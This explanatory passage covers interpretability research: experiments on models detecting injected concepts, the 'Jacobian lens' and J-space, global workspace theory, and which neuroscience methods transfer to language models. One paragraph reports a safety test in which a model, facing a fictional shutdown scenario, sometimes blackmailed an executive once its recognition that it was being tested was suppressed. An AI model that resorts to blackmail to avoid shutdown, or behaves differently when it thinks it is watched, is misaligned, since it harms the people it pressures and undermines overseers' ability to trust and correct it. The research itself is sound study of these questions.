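Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so a measured rate of 20% could mean a true rate of about 11–33%, and choosing the best combination tends to inflate the result. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The gap between the two rates is still far too large to be chance.

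A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a detection before or while naming the concept. This rule matters because steering makes a model write about the concept. Once the word "bread" is in the reply, the model can infer from the text, as any reader could, that bread was the injected concept. Before that point, the only trace of the injection is in the hidden states, so a correct "yes" has to depend on them.

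Naming the concept after saying "yes" is less impressive, as Lindsey acknowledges, because steering alone could produce the word. The evidence for introspection therefore rests mostly on the "yes". Lindsey tested several other explanations for it:

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection makes the model say "yes" to anything | 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater | No increase in "yes" |
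| "Yes" gives the model an excuse to talk about the concept | Invite it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | Still 18% successful detections in 50 trials |
| Any disturbance is enough | Inject random directions | Detections in 9 of 100 trials, and only at higher strengths |

The first test is weaker than it looks because injection could tip an uncertain answer towards "yes" without changing a certain one. The model is presumably certain that humans can't breathe underwater, but it may well be unsure whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey also found that when the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Yet only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of it. So injection made "yes" more common for an uncertain question, mostly without the model recognising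 the concept. The result also shows that the absence of false alarms in the main experiment depended on its wording. Uncertain questions about the outside world would make a better control.

A reply can also combine a real detection with invented details. When Lindsey subtracted concept directions at a suitable strength, the model claimed to detect something about as often as when they were added. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent pattern, and Lindsey suspects the model made them up. Even in the successful trials, its descriptions of the injected thought as "overly intense" may be embellishment.

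The same mixture appeared in an experiment resembling choice blindness. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote a random word, such as "bread", into its reply. The model normally said afterwards that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word and make up a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its earlier hidden states. In that sense its claim of intention is a genuine report, even though the reason is a confabulation.

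Models could produce these results without a general ability to inspect their hidden states. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is several narrow mechanisms, including one that flags unusual activity. The best layer for the "bread" experiment was earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two use different mechanisms. The base models Lindsey tested had many false alarms and no success overall, so later training seems to matter. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and each experiment used only one or a few prompts.

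### A follow-up from the same company

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to injected thoughts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote the start of the model's reply, which claimed to detect an injected thought, and left the model to name it. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". The researchers found "elephant" represented in the hidden states while the model was still reading the question, which suggests the answer was not a random guess.

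They then injected other concepts into the question. When they injected "lightning", the model named it at the right point in its reply and not before. In a test with 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. They also found a small group of attention heads that pass such information between tokens. Switching off these heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

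This supports Lindsey's claim that a model's reports can depend on its hidden states, and identifies some of the parts involved. But it doesn't test the more surprising claim that the model can notice an injection, because the researchers had supplied the "yes". It also comes from the same company, so it is not an independent replication.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

Injected thoughts were a small part of that study. Its main aim was to find the concepts in a hidden state that the model could put into words, whether or not it does so. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes in a hidden state affect what the model writes. If h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state of token t in layer ℓ, they calculated

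J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where t′ is the same token or a later one, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Each entry in the table J(ℓ) shows how much a small change in one number of the hidden state changes one number in the last layer. Applying J(ℓ) to a hidden state, followed by the model's usual output step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that this hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

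The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one prompt. For example, a direction that represents "spider" may raise the score of "8" in a question about legs. Averaged over 1,000 varied prompts, that effect should mostly disappear, leaving the direction's effect on the score of the word "spider" itself.

The method gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space component of a hidden state as the part they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction changed the answer to rugby. They then made similar swaps using ordinary concept directions,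 which they split into a J-space component and the rest. Swapping the J-space component brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, which contained about 93% of the variance.

These directions were chosen for their effect on words, so their effect on reports is expected. Many of them also affected reasoning that the model never wrote down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar questions.

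Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space in this way. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The network also contained information about the language in a form that the swap didn't change, which was enough for writing but not for answering questions.

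This may help explain the mismatch in Claude's account of addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A model might report these intermediate results correctly but still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache suspect such a gap between what the J-space contains and how the model calculates, but say the evidence is still insufficient.

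### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it, including those for speech. In this theory, we are conscious of whatever is in the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a version that adds predictions about neurons.

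| Prediction for the brain | Result in Claude |
| --- | --- |
| People can report what is in the workspace | Swapping a concept in the J-space changes the report |
| Many processes can use the same content | Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave; 76 of 192 swaps of this kind worked |
| The workspace holds little at once | About 25 directions are active at a time, but only about six unrelated words from a list |
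| Content enters in an all-or-nothing way, called ignition | For a blend of two country names, early layers reflect the proportions, while later layers switch sharply from one country to the other |
| Feedback loops keep the content active | There are no such loops within a single run of the model |
| Special neurons with long connections carry the content | The content is spread over ordinary units |

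The first four rows show a resemblance in function, although some of it comes from the method. The researchers selected the directions for being reportable, so the first match was almost guaranteed. The method also looks for directions to which later layers are sensitive, so some amplification by those layers is to be expected. The researchers found that later layers amplify these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and took this as a sign that the model broadcasts them widely. The swaps in reasoning tasks are better evidence, because the method did not guarantee that they would work.

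The evidence for ignition is also incomplete. In the brain, ignition distinguishes a stimulus that a person becomes aware of from a weaker one they miss. The experiment with country names always used a strong stimulus and tested which of two interpretations prevailed. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images at different levels of contrast, then checking whether the J-space responds only above some threshold while the response in earlier layers rises gradually with contrast.

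The last two rows show clear differences. A model can partly make up for the lack of feedback by writing a token and then reading it, and its layers also work one after another. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the J-space shares only some of the structure the theory describes. Their results show that, in the models they studied, a small part of each hidden state serves both reports and flexible reasoning, but not that the models achieve this in the same way as the brain.

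The results also don't settle whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. Dehaene and Naccache argue that explaining how conscious information is processed will eventually leave nothing else to explain, so they give the resemblance more weight than someone who rejects that view would. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

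The model's descriptions of its own experience don't help much either. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5's accounts of its "stream of consciousness" became detached and mechanical, but so did its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. Both seem to come from a general ability to describe experiences, whoever they belong to, so the model's accounts are poor evidence that it is observing itself.

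### When does a self-report count as evidence?

A self-report counts as evidence about a model's internal state when an independent measurement of that state agrees with it. In the injection experiments, researchers know part of the state because they created it. They need to measure a state that arises naturally, and ideally change it to see whether the report changes too.

A model's record on injected concepts doesn't remove this need. Suppose a model, asked whether it is in some state, says "yes" 20% of the time when it is and 3% of the time when it isn't. If the state is present half of the time, a "yes" raises its probability from 50% to 87%, but a "no" only lowers it to 45%, so a denial is very weak evidence. If the state is present 1% of the time, a "yes" raises its probability to only about 6%, so a claim to be in a rare state is usually wrong.

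One of the safety tests by Gurnee and colleagues comes close to meeting the standard. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71% of its replies, the model wrote that the scenario was a test. The lens had already shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. Removing the directions for these and related words reduced such statements to 3% of replies and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. The drop in statements is partly expected, since removing the direction for "fake" makes a model less likely to write that word. The change in behaviour is more informative because it suggests that recognising the test had affected what the model did.

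However, the lens measures what the model is disposed to say, so it is not a fully independent check. If a model were disposed to misdescribe how it adds, the lens might show the same mistake. Tracing the computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but according to Kahn, a human expert needs several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words.

Researchers who have only a chat window can't make either measurement, but they can treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test its predictions. For example, errors of exactly 10 would fit a forgotten carry, as with the column adder. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could also make these errors when its estimate is poor, but it should make them even in sums that need no carrying.

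## Which neuroscience tools transfer to language models, and which do not?

Researchers could tell that Claude had misdescribed its own addition because they had traced the computation separately. Neuroscientists usually don't know the right explanation for the part of the brain they are studying, so it is hard for them to tell whether a method works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying neuroscience's standard methods to a computer chip, whose workings were already known.

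### A chip as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed its circuits under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record every transistor. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. (The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour was really just the game starting up.)

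Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that each hold one number. A good method should lead towards that description.

Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered for some games but not others, including some whose removal stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

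For the tuning curves, they counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning, and some of the curves had a single peak, like those of many neurons. Yet none of the five transistors shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as the picture did.

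Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet assuming that they worked independently predicted very poorly how many of 64 transistors would switch together. Neuroscientists find the same combination in brains and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. Averaging the activity over small areas of the chip produced rhythms that differed from area to area, much like those in the brain, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation.

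Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, a common way of estimating which brain areas influence each other. It fits two models to the activity Y of one area, the first using only Y's own past and the second adding the past of another area, X:

Y(t) = Σ aₖY(t−k) + e₁(t)

Y(t) = Σ bₖY(t−k) + Σ cₖX(t−k) + e₂(t)

If the errors e₂ are clearly smaller than e₁, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. But this only measures prediction, so if an unrecorded third area sends a signal to X and, a moment later, to Y, X's past will help predict Y even if X has no effect on it. On the chip, the method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of calculations. But it also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

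The last analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are important features of the chip, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it. They concluded that the results looked surprisingly like results from brains and fell well short of an understanding of the chip.

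### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that brains and processors differ greatly. For instance, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. But they see little reason why the methods should work better on a brain than on a processor, since a brain is larger, noisier and harder to record.

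Their lesion experiment had another weakness, which they acknowledge. Starting up a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and the lesions might have been far more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as an addition. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by using minimal pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". These prompts differ far less than Donkey Kong and Pitfall do, and comparing them is like running two programs that differ in one instruction. The chip lesions failed partly because of the stimuli, so their failure doesn't show that lesions are useless.

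*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes testing methods on a known system as "a seminal principle" and suggests doing the same in tinnitus research.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience tools than a chip. The networks learn to perform difficult tasks, and their units work in parallel and add up weighted inputs, as neurons do. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network performs its task, because researchers who already know how a system works may let that knowledge steer them to the right answer and then credit the method.

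Without a known answer, the method has to prove itself by making predictions. Lindsay proposes four grades of success:

1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
2. They provide some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. They suggest a specific new experiment.
4. The new experiment confirms the prediction.

An analysis of a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images might split the activity of one layer into a part that reflects the digit and a part that reflects the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise part should make the network more accurate. If accuracy doesn't improve, the analysis is probably wrong, even if it is plausible.

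Lindsay's paper is a proposal and doesn't run these tests, but it cites earlier results that count against two popular tools. Several studies found that how strongly a unit responds to one kind of stimulus is a poor guide to how well the network performs, and that greater selectivity can even be associated with worse performance. A study of recurrent networks found that the similarity tables used in RSA depended partly on features unrelated to the networks' function. Changes in activity over time were a more consistent guide to the computation.

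A confirmed prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a known design, because two different mechanisms can lead to the same prediction. It would be best to test a method both on systems with a known design and on systems without one.

The same doubts apply when researchers use an artificial network as a model of the brain. They usually consider it a better model if its activity predicts neural recordings, but Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, question how much this reveals about the brain's computations. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe two networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English, whose hidden states predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so a good match didn't mean that their brains were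 doing the task the network was trained on.

### Tool by tool

Lindsay's rule is that a tool can be used on an artificial network if the network doesn't violate the tool's assumptions. For language models, this gives the following picture:

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast designs | Yes | The same model can process both prompts, but they need matching for tokens as well as words |
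| Decoding | Yes | The recordings are exact, but a probe needs comparing with embeddings and random layers |
| RSA | Yes, as a description | It works without matching individual units, but similar tables don't imply similar mechanisms |
| Tuning curves and preferred stimuli | Partly | They are easy to measure, but one unit can help represent many concepts |
| Lesions | Yes, with more precision | Researchers can remove any unit and restore it, but have to choose a sensible replacement value |
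| Stimulation | Yes, with more precision | Researchers control the direction and strength, but doses need scaling to the hidden states |
| Granger causality | Unnecessary | Researchers know the connections and can test their effects directly |
| Reaction time | Weakly | Every token passes through the same layers |
| Anatomical neighbourhood | Not within a layer | The order of the units is arbitrary |
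| Spatial averaging | Unnecessary | Researchers can record every unit separately |
| Rhythms | No | A standard transformer has no ongoing activity between tokens |
| Noise correction | Mostly unnecessary | The same prompt produces the same hidden states |
| Studies of development | In a different form | Developers can save copies of a model during training |

The controls in the first six rows come from experiments on language models. For example, the dispute over language localizers showed why the replacement value matters, and the 17-model audit by Wu and colleagues showed how much results depend on the dose.

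Several of these tools are more powerful in language models than in brains because researchers can record all of a model's internal activity. According to Mineault and colleagues, neuroscientists can record almost every neuron at once only in very small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans* and zebrafish, although one team has recorded up to a million neurons in mice. Lindsay points out that when a result makes no sense, a neuroscientist can blame signals from a region that nobody recorded, but a researcher studying an artificial network has to admit that the analysis is the problem.

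Exact repetition helps most with lesions. A neurologist seldom has detailed language tests from before a patient's stroke, so the usual comparison is with other people, who differ in many ways. With a language model, a researcher can run the intact and the damaged versions on the same prompt:

effect of the lesion = answer of the damaged model − answer of the intact model

The two runs differ only in the lesion, so the lesion must have caused any change. But it may still be unclear what the damaged part normally does.

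### Time, place and noise

Harder problems usually take people longer, but a transformer's computation for each token doesn't grow with the difficulty of the question. Depth is a possible substitute for reaction time. A researcher can apply the model's final output step to the hidden state at each layer and note the earliest layer at which the right answer ranks highest. If "Lima" appears at layer 18 for one question and layer 26 for another, the second question may have needed more steps. But the output step is designed for the last layer, so an answer could be present earlier in a form this method can't detect.

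For reasoning models, the number of tokens written before the answer is a better substitute, and it showed differences in o1-preview that accuracy did not. But training and instructions also affect how much a model writes, so a high count may reflect a wordy style rather than a hard problem. Comparing matched questions within one model, under the same instructions, avoids most of this problem.

Location means something in the brain because nearby neurons are often connected and have similar tuning. Within a layer of a language model, it means nothing. In simplified form, the feed-forward part of a layer computes

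y = W₂ f(W₁x),

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is applied to each unit separately. Swapping two units means swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching columns of W₂, and the output stays exactly the same. "Unit 17" and "unit 18" are therefore no closer to each other than to unit 3,000. Brain-imaging methods that look for clusters of neighbouring voxels have no direct counterpart. Layers and attention heads are real divisions that can serve as regions. Researchers can also group units by how similarly they respond, although such groups depend on the prompts.

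An fMRI voxel averages the activity of many neurons, so if half of them become more active and the other half become less active by the same amount, the average doesn't change. Some neuroscience methods exist partly because of this limitation. Mineault and colleagues explain that distances between patterns of activity can survive when each measurement mixes many neurons, which is one reason fMRI researchers study the geometry of responses. Averaging a model's units would discard information for no benefit, except perhaps a fairer comparison with fMRI. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is still useful for models, but researchers who can examine every unit need it less.

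Rhythms depend on activity that continues over time, which a transformer lacks because it has no feedback loops. A unit's activity can still rise and fall from token to token, for example at the end of every sentence, but this may only reflect the rhythm of the text. Recurrent networks have activity that evolves over time, and Mineault and colleagues note that newer state-space models could make methods for studying it relevant again.

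Neurons respond slightly differently each time the same stimulus appears, so neuroscientists average over repetitions and estimate how well any model could predict such noisy data. A language model's hidden states barely vary when a prompt is repeated, so researchers don't need these steps, but they still need many different prompts because results vary from prompt to prompt. Neuroscientists also study how the noise in different neurons is related. Lindsay argues that such studies would be hard to reproduce in an artificial network, because researchers would have to add the noise themselves and the results would depend on how they added it.

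Studies of brain development have a more useful counterpart in comparisons of training checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. These comparisons can show when an ability appears and which internal changes accompany it. Researchers can also repeat the training with different data, which they can't do with a child. But genes and evolution guide the development of a brain, while a model usually starts from random weights and sees text in an order that its developers choose. Checkpoints can therefore reveal the order in which a model learns two things, but not whether people learn them in that order or for the same reason.

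### More concepts than units

The biggest problem for methods that study one unit at a time is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a model that needed a separate such direction for each concept could represent only 4,096 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more by using directions that aren't quite at right angles, which causes some interference between concepts.

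Here is an invented example with three concepts and only two units:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the corresponding number in that concept's row and adds the results. For a text about sport, this gives 1 for sport and −0.5 for both law and music, so a threshold at zero picks out the right concept. For a text about music and sport, the unit values are the sum of the two rows. The readings are then 0.5 for music and sport and −1 for law, so the threshold still works. If all three concepts are present, the values cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition is therefore practical only if few concepts are active at once.

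Studying the units one by one would be misleading here. Unit 1 responds most to law and unit 2 to music, so a search for preferred stimuli would find no unit for sport, even though the network represents it just as well. Setting unit 1 to zero would remove law completely, but it would also lower the readings for music and sport from 1 to 0.75.

Interference shrinks in larger networks. The typical overlap between two random directions among d units is 1/√d, or about 0.016 for 4,096 units. If k other concepts are active at full strength, they typically disturb a reading by about

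√(k/d),

which is 0.1 for 40 concepts and 0.5 for 1,000. A model can thus store a huge number of concepts, as long as a given text uses only a small fraction of them.

This may explain why Wu and colleagues could steer models by adding a direction, while forcing a single unit to a high value damaged the text without changing its subject. It also helps explain why decoding and RSA, which use many units together, transfer better than preferred stimuli. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the separate concepts, but the results depend on how the autoencoders were trained.

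Keller and Eisenmann also treat units that respond to several unrelated concepts as an obstacle to explaining language models. Mineault and colleagues suggest that representations are more tangled in artificial networks than in brains. One possible reason is that the models have less capacity. Mineault and colleagues put the number of connections in the human neocortex at about 100 trillion, at least 100 times the number of weights in the largest models in 2024, yet a model learns from far more text than anyone could read. Neuroscientists face the problem too, and have increasingly turned from single neurons to populations as recordings have grown.

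### Tools that brains do not allow

Some of the best tools for language models have no real equivalent in neuroscience. One is the gradient, which software can compute for every unit in a single backward pass. Lesioning the units of Llama 3 8B one at a time would take 131,072 runs for every prompt. However, gradients can give badly wrong estimates of the effect of a change as large as a lesion.

Researchers can also read the weights. For instance, they can estimate which words a unit directly promotes by multiplying its outgoing weights by the table the model uses to score tokens. If the highest scores belong to "are", "were" and "have", the unit may help the model write plural verbs. This method needs no prompt, but the estimate leaves out anything later layers do with the unit's output.

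Complete access to a system's wiring isn't enough to explain how it works. When Jonas and Kording analyzed the connections in a processor chip, the analysis sorted the transistors into several types, even though the chip has only one physical type. The groups reflected where the transistors were in the circuit, and Jonas and Kording were still nowhere near explaining how the processor works.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity on one input with its activity on another, which provides evidence that researchers can't get from the model's wiring. Neuroscientists can stimulate and silence groups of cells, but they can't replace the activity of one brain region during one sentence with its exact activity during another while leaving everything else alone. Researchers can also make cruder changes to a model, such as deleting a layer or swapping two.

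### How much of neuroscience should researchers adopt?

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* argues for adopting neuroscience's framework as well as its tools. It sorts methods by Marr's three levels and says researchers need different methods at each level to connect a network's structure with its behaviour. Jonas and Kording's work on the chip lends this some support. Engineers explain the chip through instructions, adders, logic gates and transistors, and can say how each builds on the next, whereas the neuroscience methods mostly produced facts about transistors and areas of the chip. However, Jonas and Kording knew about Marr's levels and still couldn't get from one to the next with the tools they had. The framework can help researchers see which part of an explanation is missing, but they still have to find that part themselves.

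Mineault and colleagues are more selective. They list differences between brains and artificial networks in access, noise, feedback, capacity and development, and warn that some tools from each field are irrelevant to the other. But they also match ten kinds of neuroscience method, including tuning curves, decoding and causal manipulation, with counterparts for artificial networks, and they want more exchange between the two fields. Their list of differences can help researchers choose which tools to borrow.

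Other researchers prefer circuit analysis, which starts from units and connections and aims for an explanation close to a computer program. The argument for it is that complete access to a model makes many indirect methods unnecessary, because a researcher can change one part and watch another instead of estimating whether the first influences the second. However, a circuit usually explains one narrow task, and superposition makes it hard to decide what the parts of the circuit should be. The contrast with neuroscience can also be exaggerated, since leading researchers in this field have described their work as the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks".

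The approaches worked well together in an early study of a network that classifies images. Researchers first searched for units that seemed to respond to curves, using constructed images and the natural images that activated the units most. They then presented curves at controlled angles and plotted tuning curves, which confirmed that different units responded most strongly to different orientations. Finally, they studied how units in successive layers connect to form a circuit that detects curves. Mineault and colleagues remark that the early steps would have been familiar to Hubel and Wiesel, who pioneered the study of the visual cortex. The same sequence is harder to follow in a language model because language has no property as easy to vary as the angle of a curve.

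Lindsay would like to go further and merge the fields. In a later paper, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau argue that artificial networks can provide a "much-needed test" of neuroscience's tools. At a workshop reported by The Transmitter, Lindsay proposed calling the combined field "neural systems understanding" and said that neuroscience would probably benefit most. That seems plausible, since researchers can try a new method on thousands of artificial networks, and change each one to check the results, before using it on an animal.
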